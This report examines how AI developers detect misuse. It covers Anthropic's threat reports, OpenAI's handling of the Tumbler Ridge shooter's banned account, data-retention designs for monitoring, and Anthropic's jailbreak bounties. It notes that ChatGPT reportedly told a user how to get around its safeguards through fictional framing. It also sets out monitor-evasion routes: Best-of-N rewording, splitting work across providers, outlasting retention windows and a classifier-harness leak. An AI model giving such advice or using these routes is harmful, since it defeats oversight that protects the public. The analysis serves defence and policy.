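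It is unclear whether detection became faster, because Anthropic didn't report how long GTG-10007 ran before anyone noticed, and no start date is available for the 2025 campaign. Other cases suggest that attackers could still operate for weeks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks.

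In one of the ShinyHunters attacks, the hackers went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation can expose that kind of attack and help the next victim, but it can't prevent the theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was building prototypes to spot autonomous attacks early. The 2026 report contains no figures on how well they work.

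Anthropic's disclosure improved. It published internet addresses, web domains or malware names for several operations, though not for GTG-10007. One case also has outside support, because Microsoft had separately described how a Russian espionage group took over hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices. Anthropic was also more open about failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it helped over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. But Anthropic collected nine months of cases into one report, so some took much longer to disclose than the 2025 campaign, which took two months.

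### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

Threat reports like these are good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible but poor evidence of how common it is, because the company chooses the cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It also reports finding no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards may explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed some attacks.

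A detection rate is the share of malicious operations that a developer catches. Developers can't calculate it because they don't know how many operations they missed, and a rise in bans doesn't necessarily mean the rate has improved. If a company bans 100 of 200 malicious accounts in one year and 300 of 3,000 in the next, bans triple but the detection rate falls from 50% to 10%.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people have been removed from the platform. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while the adviser who built a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service apparently used only one. Someone using a stolen key may have no account to ban. People also return after being banned, and each new ban adds to the total without removing another person. After Anthropic shut down a service that gave virologists in unsupported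 countries hidden access to Claude, its operator was back within days.

That service also sent some of its traffic through an arrangement with zero data retention. When a company does have records, it can learn more from them than from a count of bans. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The review gives some idea of how often such users do worrying work, but it covers only users Anthropic had already linked to a state.

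Tips from outsiders show that Anthropic misses some operations. It learned of a Russian propaganda effort in the Central African Republic from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group, and of a Kenyan one from OpenAI. Anthropic could also use such tips to estimate roughly what share of operations it detects. If outsiders independently found 20 operations and Anthropic had already caught 15 of them, it would be catching about 75%, at least for operations visible from outside. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison.

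A developer could also hire testers to run fake campaigns, then count how many its monitors miss. Real spies might be harder to spot than the testers, though.

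## The Tumbler Ridge account that OpenAI banned but did not report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its usage policy but had not told the police.

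OpenAI's monitoring had therefore identified a dangerous person well in advance. The dispute since then has been over how people at the company responded to the warning.

### What the reviewers decided

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 26 February, in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral.

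*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reporting threshold at the time as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A conversation can be alarming without meeting that threshold. Van Rootselaar had played out violent scenarios with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026), but a novelist or an unhappy teenager with no intention of hurting anyone might do the same. If the user names no target and no date, a reviewer has little evidence that violence is imminent.

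OpenAI confirmed that its staff had considered going to the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a brief from McGill University researchers to two federal ministers, says that the system had flagged the shooter's conversations several times and that employees debated a referral to the police.

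The shooting happened almost eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. A threshold designed for emergencies will miss someone who is dangerous but not yet ready to act. This suggests that the rule itself was at least part of the problem, not just how the reviewers applied it.

OpenAI was also slow to contact the authorities after the attack. According to Seek Your Sounds, the British Columbia government told reporters that the company had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack and didn't mention the account. The day after the meeting, OpenAI asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. It isn't clear whether anyone at the meeting knew about the account, but a company that might need to report an urgent threat should already have known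 how to contact the police.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by using another ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it didn't catch her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary didn't explain how Van Rootselaar had avoided detection.

Banning the account without reporting it therefore did little to protect anyone. It may even have left OpenAI knowing less about the user, because reviewers of a new account wouldn't see the history that had worried their colleagues in June.

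OpenAI has since described some of her conversations in a court filing, which Bot Mutiny covered in *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company said ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also said she had complained about updates from autumn 2025, which means she was still using ChatGPT months after the ban.

OpenAI cited these figures to defend the model, but they reflect less well on its monitoring. Few users can have received 1,800 refusals, so a running count might have flagged her again. It isn't clear how many of the refusals came after the ban, and the total doesn't include the requests that ChatGPT answered. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had advised her on how to get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders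 release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### Why most flags are false

It would go badly if a company reported everyone its systems flag for violence. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are planning violence. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than 0.1% of its flags are correct. The detector is very accurate by ordinary standards, but there are about ten million harmless users for each dangerous one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

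Human review improves these odds. Suppose that cautious reviewers refer 81 of the 90 dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones. With a lower threshold for referral, they refer 88 of the dangerous users but also 5% of the harmless ones.

| Illustrative stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
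| Referred to police, higher threshold | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Referred to police, lower threshold | 88 | About 5,000 | 1.7% |

Lowering the threshold identifies seven more dangerous people but also refers another 4,000 harmless people to the police, or about 570 for each additional correct referral. Whether that is justified depends partly on how the police respond. A quiet records check does very little harm to an innocent person, while sending armed officers to their door could do a lot.

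The result also depends on numbers nobody knows. If 1,000 users were planning violence instead of 100, almost 1% of the detector's flags would be correct, about ten times the share in the example.

This arithmetic is a good reason not to report every flag, but a weaker defence of the decision not to report Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. People had already read the conversations, judged them serious enough for a ban and discussed calling the police. Dangerous users are probably much more common among accounts that get that far than among flagged accounts in general, although OpenAI would need to follow up its past cases to know how much more common.

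### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help them with difficult cases. She wrote that the new criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025.

That concession is important, but OpenAI made it knowing what the user had gone on to do. A better test would give reviewers the June conversations mixed with similar ones from harmless users, without telling them which was which. O'Leary also did not say how many accounts OpenAI referred before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much lower the threshold is in practice.

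OpenAI has changed how it interprets its reporting test more than it has changed the wording. In April 2026, it still said the test was an "imminent and credible" risk, but added that staff assess the most serious cases against structured criteria.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of how readily its automated systems flag violence. Some of the work on the referral criteria had begun "several months" before the letter, which was also before the shooting. But the new criteria don't affect old cases unless someone reopens them. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to tell the RCMP.

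Some responses don't involve the police. Under parental controls introduced in autumn 2025, OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. A relative may understand a strange conversation better than a police officer would, and a mistaken alert usually has milder consequences. However, someone has to set up both features beforehand, and alerting a relative could be dangerous if that person is the intended victim.

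### The case for reporting more, and the case against

People who want a lower threshold point out that a missed referral may lead to deaths, whereas an unnecessary one may lead to a frightening visit. Solomon said that Canadians expect companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". Someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. The police can also check things that OpenAI's reviewers can't, such as whether officers already know the person or whether there are guns in the house.

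OpenAI argues for restraint because too much enforcement also harms people, since a police visit can be distressing. The risk falls heavily on users in a mental health crisis, who may write disturbing things without meaning to act on them. Police also have limited time, and officers who receive thousands of poor referrals may stop taking them seriously.

Privacy advocates worry about how compulsory reporting to the police would affect other users. Owen and Hayes want the government to regulate chatbots, but they regard such reporting as a last resort because it would mean large-scale surveillance. A company that faces penalties for missing a threat has good reason to read more conversations and to report whenever it is in doubt. Users who know this may stop confiding in chatbots, including people the chatbot would have advised to seek help. Geist, a law professor, would rather require companies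 to be more open about how they handle these cases than require them to report users.

The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police once reviewers have banned them over violence. It is a much weaker argument for sending automated flags straight to the police, because people had already reviewed the account and OpenAI didn't need a wider search to find this user.

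### What Canada has done

Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and came away disappointed. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, Solomon said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute could therefore examine the referral rules without relying on OpenAI's summary.

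Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, its online safety bill, on 10 June. Under the text published by Parliament, if a user expressed an intention to cause death or serious injury, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. The chatbot's operator would also have to give a new regulator its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and the number of times it had notified them. The public would normally see the criteria and the number, but not the circumstances of each case.

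These provisions don't require a company to report anyone. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a column carried by a Canadian civil liberties group, warns that the crisis rule could expose conversations to the police. That misreads the rule, which directs the user to a service and doesn't require the company to send the conversation anywhere. The column's concern about disclosure is more plausible. A company that has to publish its number of referrals may worry that a low number would look bad after the next attack, and report more people to protect itself.

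The bill also allows fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. But *Bill C-34* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Torys, predicts that the bill will take a long time to come into effect, because the government would first have to set up the regulator and consult on detailed rules.

British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short, and in September she asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

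The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI. The office asked the company in February about its policies and Van Rootselaar's exchanges with its applications. It opened the investigation in June, when OpenAI didn't comply, and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

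### The lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in the spring to say he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. In September, witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits, and Eby blamed OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then also sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police.

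OpenAI responded that month by asking the court to dismiss the cases and arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It also tried to keep the conversations sealed, citing the province's privacy law among other grounds. On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, mainly for advice about weapons. She noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province opposed sealing. If the released logs include the conversations from June 2025, outsiders can compare what the reviewers saw with the threshold they applied.

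On 7 December, OpenAI asked again for dismissal, this time arguing that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It said it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The comparison partly favours OpenAI, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, while a reviewer reads a stranger's messages. But the reviewers had found this user worrying enough to ban. If the courts agree with OpenAI, companies will still largely decide for themselves when to refer users to the police in the United States. If the courts find a duty, companies will have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, and many more harmless users could be reported.

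## Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models, and storage held by customers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, even for business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Some of those customers had promised similar confidentiality to their own clients.

Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced systems that let customers hold the records instead. The developer's software still searches the records for misuse, but the developer's staff can't read them. The two systems differ most in who finds out about a suspicious pattern and who can stop it.

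### What the rule covers

Anthropic applies the rule to models it considers a substantial step up from earlier generations and more dangerous if misused, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them. It designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, their 5.1 versions on 31 August and their 5.2 versions on 9 November. Each Fable model is the Mythos model of the same number with extra safeguards, so Anthropic sells Fable widely and offers Mythos only to approved partners. The definition of a Covered Model has no numerical threshold, so customers can't tell in advance whether the next model will qualify.

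The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stays with the cloud company. The rule changed nothing for users of Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

These organisations could keep ZDR for older models and turn on retention in only one workspace, a separately managed part of an account. A law firm could therefore use Fable 5 to build its website and an older model to read clients' confidential documents, though the older model is less capable.

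### Why Anthropic wants to see many requests together

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. One of its examples is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times and needs only one version to get through.

Suppose each rewording has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, that chance rises to more than 99%.

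Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because they all ask for the same thing. A classifier that reliably recognises the subject might block all 500. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than this calculation suggests.

A safeguard that checks each request separately treats the five-hundredth attempt to get something forbidden the same as the first. Anyone who looked at the account's history would see hundreds of nearly identical attempts, which are hard to explain innocently. Repetition alone is weak evidence of misuse, though, because many businesses send a model the same template thousands of times with small changes.

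Best-of-N isn't the strongest reason to store text, however, because Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers even under ordinary ZDR. If the classifiers flagged just 50 of the 500 attempts, Anthropic could notice the number of flags without storing the attacker's text.

Stored text is more useful when no single request looks bad enough to flag. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question could come from a researcher, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

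Anthropic also cites state espionage and data extortion, both of which it has found in its own traffic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, adds the theft of business customers' credentials to these reasons. The company denied wanting the data for training and said it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

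### Who can read the stored conversations

Under the June rule, no Anthropic employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Each access creates a log entry that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. Some customers can also add their own encryption keys and get records of who has looked at their data.

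These controls mainly protect customers from curious or careless employees, not from a court order.

According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, so a session flagged by mistake can be kept for that long instead of 30 days.

### Why regulated firms objected

Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, The Next Web reported. It also expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule.

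Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The article attributes this partly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It calls this kind of storage a violation, which is too strong because the GDPR allows suppliers to store personal data under certain conditions. The Next Web more cautiously called such storage "awkward to sign off" under the law.

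The rule caused serious practical problems for customers, who told Anthropic that they have to notify all their own clients and update contracts when they add a supplier that holds sensitive data. Many also work under rules about who may see particular information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. A lawyer, for example, may not be able to let an Anthropic reviewer read a client's file, even if a classifier has flagged it. A shorter retention window wouldn't have solved this, because the reviewer might read the file on the first day.

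On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI complained that "some recent frontier-model deployments" required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly compared the two companies. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

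Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), 13 days later. It said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. EFS was therefore probably more than a quick reply to OpenAI, and Anthropic's customers had evidently been pressing for a change before OpenAI offered them an alternative.

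The original rule had no alternative for 12 weeks, and Fable 5, which was withdrawn three days after launch, was unavailable for part of that time. EFS customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack pointed out, although some headlines said Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement. The June rule also still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

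### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

Suppose a bank has ZDR with Private Safety Processing, and an employee asks a model about a software flaw. The model answers, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check the exchange in isolation. If a classifier flags it for referral or a sampling policy selects it, OpenAI's software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own cloud storage.

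The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, summarises these details from OpenAI's implementation guide. If the bank manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

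Automated systems can then compare the record with others from the same customer. If they find a worrying pattern, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of the activity, and use these to decide whether to act. The bank receives a fuller alert and can investigate in its own systems. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant text.

The keys prevent people at OpenAI from seeing the text, but OpenAI's software still has to read the text to analyse it. The model also reads every prompt to answer it.

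Because OpenAI's system stores only some exchanges, it may miss patterns made up of harmless-looking parts. Suppose, for illustration, that it samples 1% of exchanges and that the classifiers refer none of an attacker's requests for storage. If the attacker rewords a request 500 times, the system has about a 96% chance of storing at least two of the attempts. If another attacker plans a break-in through five innocent-looking questions, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Detecting the second attacker therefore depends on classifiers referring even slightly suspicious exchanges for storage.

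OpenAI calls the version that stores encrypted text on its own servers Private Retention. In August it said that customers would control the keys and that its staff would have no copies. Its developer documentation doesn't explain how people would then unlock the text for a legally required review. A customer worried about court orders would be better off storing the records itself.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September and produced one. By late November, its documentation referred readers to an appendix of the paper for more about Private Retention. The phased rollout to API customers had begun on 22 September. The paper and the implementation guide are OpenAI's own accounts of the system, so customers still have to trust that it works as described.

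OpenAI's developer page *Retrieve a safety alert* describes alerts about AI agents that may have moved or opened data, or destroyed something, without permission. Each alert includes the time, the model and the type of problem. For ZDR requests, the field for a short explanation is empty, so an investigator would have to find the conversation in the customer's own records to understand what happened.

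### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). If the same bank used EFS with Fable 5.2, its prompts and the model's answers would go into cloud storage that the bank controls. The bank would set the access rules and could encrypt the data with its own key.

Monitoring software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials and agents that exceed their instructions. Anthropic's descriptions don't mention sampling, so its software may have more exchanges to compare than OpenAI's.

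When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect the report from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the tools the team already uses for other security alerts. A Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Nobody at Anthropic has to review it, and the bank's staff decide what to do.

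On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the safeguards, including monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Microsoft's platform did not yet support EFS when the beta began.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | All prompts and outputs | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Prompts and outputs |
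| Who stores it | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Some customers can add their own | The customer can add its own, and OpenAI's key is then not enough | The customer, if it chooses |
| Software that reads it | Anthropic's automated safety systems | OpenAI's automated safety systems | Anthropic's systems, or those of Amazon or Google on services they operate |
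| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI sees only category and severity | The customer |
| Who can act on an alert | Anthropic | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

In the last column, the customer's power to act is in addition to the live classifiers, which can still block individual requests. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention receiving even the category of an alert.

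Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the companies in August, before Anthropic announced EFS. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS favours the customer more than OpenAI's system does, because the customer now appears to hold both the case and the alert.

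This control has drawbacks for customers. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for the storage. Under EFS, customers can't submit new batch jobs or use Anthropic's hosted agents, and those that manage their own key lose a feature that makes a Covered Model's answers follow a fixed format. Customers also have to investigate the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security chiefs that they would now have to staff the alert queue. Unlike a large bank, a small law firm may not have people to do this.

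The bank, as the customer, also takes on the legal exposure, because it now holds recent AI conversations that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever keeps its own copy. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies once the data reaches the customer's storage. But Anthropic says in its documentation that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under ZDR, and it makes no exception for EFS, which it presents as a form of ZDR. A firm with strict confidentiality duties should settle this in its contract.

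### What an attacker could still do

A patient attacker could spread an operation over longer than the retention window, but this doesn't work well for Best-of-N. Someone who sends one rewording a day would have at most about 30 in the window, but would need more than 16 months to make 500 attempts. Ten a day would take 50 days and leave about 300 in the window, which is still conspicuous.

Waiting out the retention period works much better for an operation with only a few steps. A hacker could ask about a company's software in January and about its security tools in March, after the first conversation had expired. Developers may keep classifier results for longer than the text, but those results help only if the earlier question triggered a classifier.

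The window might also be shorter for some EFS customers. The Stack reported that they could store the data under their own retention policies. If those policies let a customer delete records after a week, the monitoring software will have much less to compare.

An attacker can also divide the work between companies. If someone asks Claude about the software and ChatGPT about the security tools, neither company has both conversations, however long it keeps them. Developers sometimes warn each other about misuse, but OpenAI will have less to pass on if it knows only an alert's category and severity.

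A similar problem arises when criminals steal keys from several customers of one developer. Anthropic argued in September that effective detection means comparing activity "across time and accounts". Under EFS, each customer's records are kept in its own storage, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether its software can link suspicious activity across customers. If it can't, each customer may see only a small part of the criminals' campaign.

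EFS should work best when the customer is the victim. A bank has a strong reason to act if a thief is using its key or an agent has broken into its internal database, and its staff know much better than Anthropic does what normal activity looks like.

The system is weakest when the customer is the attacker. A front company set up by a state hacking group would receive the Safety Cases about its own attacks and could ignore them, or use them to learn which methods the monitoring software detects. Anthropic's approval process should keep out most such companies, and live classifiers would still block some requests. But a real company might also have a dishonest employee on the team that reviews the alerts.

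OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI receives a signal and can cut off the customer even if the customer doesn't cooperate. But OpenAI would have to decide whether to do so without reading the conversations. A firm that legitimately tests banks' security might produce the same series of severe cyber alerts as a hacking group. OpenAI can ask the customer for an explanation, but a guilty customer can choose which conversations to share.

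While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic accepted another gap by offering some of them ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 from 1 September. It later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers customers' own internal business applications, although makers of some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Live classifiers and Anthropic's other enforcement systems still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if it finds misuse.

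These customers can therefore use Anthropic's strongest widely available models without the stored records that the company had called essential. Large regulated firms are probably less likely than most customers to attack anyone. But criminals want to steal these firms' credentials, and credential theft was one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping records. The temporary arrangement makes sense as a way to keep customers, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that these models need monitoring across requests.

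### What outsiders can check

With each system, customers have to trust that the developer's staff can't read the text and that the software detects serious misuse. Gogia considered the general approach feasible, because security companies have worked with indirect signals for many years, but expected verification to be the hard part.

Two technologies could help with the first claim. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, discusses both in a conference talk (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. Remote attestation produces signed evidence of which program is running there. A customer could use that evidence to check that the program reading its conversations is the one it approved.

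Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer may need to change its monitoring program quickly when a new attack appears, but the customer would then have to check the new version or accept it on trust. Appeals and security incidents are also difficult, because someone may need to see the text to find out what went wrong.

Attestation can't show how well the approved program detects attacks. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Customers could measure part of this themselves by running harmless imitation attacks. With permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, several customers could run the same test at once, which would also show whether the software can connect activity across organisations.

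## Anthropic's rewards for breaking its classifiers

Anthropic tests its safety classifiers with simulated attacks and pays the people who succeed. In August 2024 it offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The safeguard was an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, which now screen the company's stronger models for requests about biological weapons. By February 2026 the top prize had risen to $45,000.

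### How the classifiers work

A Constitutional Classifier starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for chemical weapons. A model may explain high-school chemistry or list common medications, but it may not explain how to purify a restricted chemical or make more of it.

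Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a few pages of rules. This model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it can produce dangerous questions and answers as well as harmless ones. Software then translates the examples, rewords them and puts them in the style of known jailbreaks, which teaches the classifier to recognise a subject however someone phrases it. Anthropic also adds harmless questions from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

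The first version used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer as the model produced it. The second classifier repeatedly estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful and could stop the answer partway through. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% got past a model that relied on its own refusals, but 4.4% got past the same model with classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

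This average is only partly reassuring, because an attacker needs just one method that works. Anthropic set up the bounties to learn how hard such a method is to find.

### The 2024 bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic received 800 applications for the first bounty and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants had about two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. The full prize required one method that worked on all ten questions.

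None of the 113 reports achieved this, although nine answered more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five. Anthropic usually describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours". Its best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relied partly on testers' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

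Partial success may be of limited use to someone building a weapon. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. But this calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult, and a real attacker might find the missing answers in a textbook or get them from another model.

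One report seemed to contain answers to every question. Anthropic excluded it because the fault lay in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it was reasonable for judging the classifier, but a criminal using the same fault would still have got the answers. By May 2025, Anthropic recognised jailbreaks caused by such faults as legitimate vulnerabilities.

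The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't realistically have released it. The 2024 result showed that a very strict classifier could withstand months of attacks, but it left open whether a usable one could.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. Each participant had needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

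Anthropic reported 339 participants, but this counts only people who answered the first question, so more may have tried. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. These differences make it hard to tell whether wider participation explains why the public succeeded where invited testers had failed.

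### From single rounds to a standing programme

The next round tested an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ended on 18 May 2025. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 and invited both testers from the 2024 programme and new applicants. Anthropic didn't give a separate result for this round, but its safeguards report that month mentioned several working jailbreaks from the bounty and other testing. Most of them produced much worse answers than an unrestricted model.

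Anthropic tested one expert's jailbreak further in a trial with 24 people who had scientific training but no experience in biology. They had two or three days to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Those using the jailbreak did no better than those with only internet search, while those with an unrestricted model did significantly better. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

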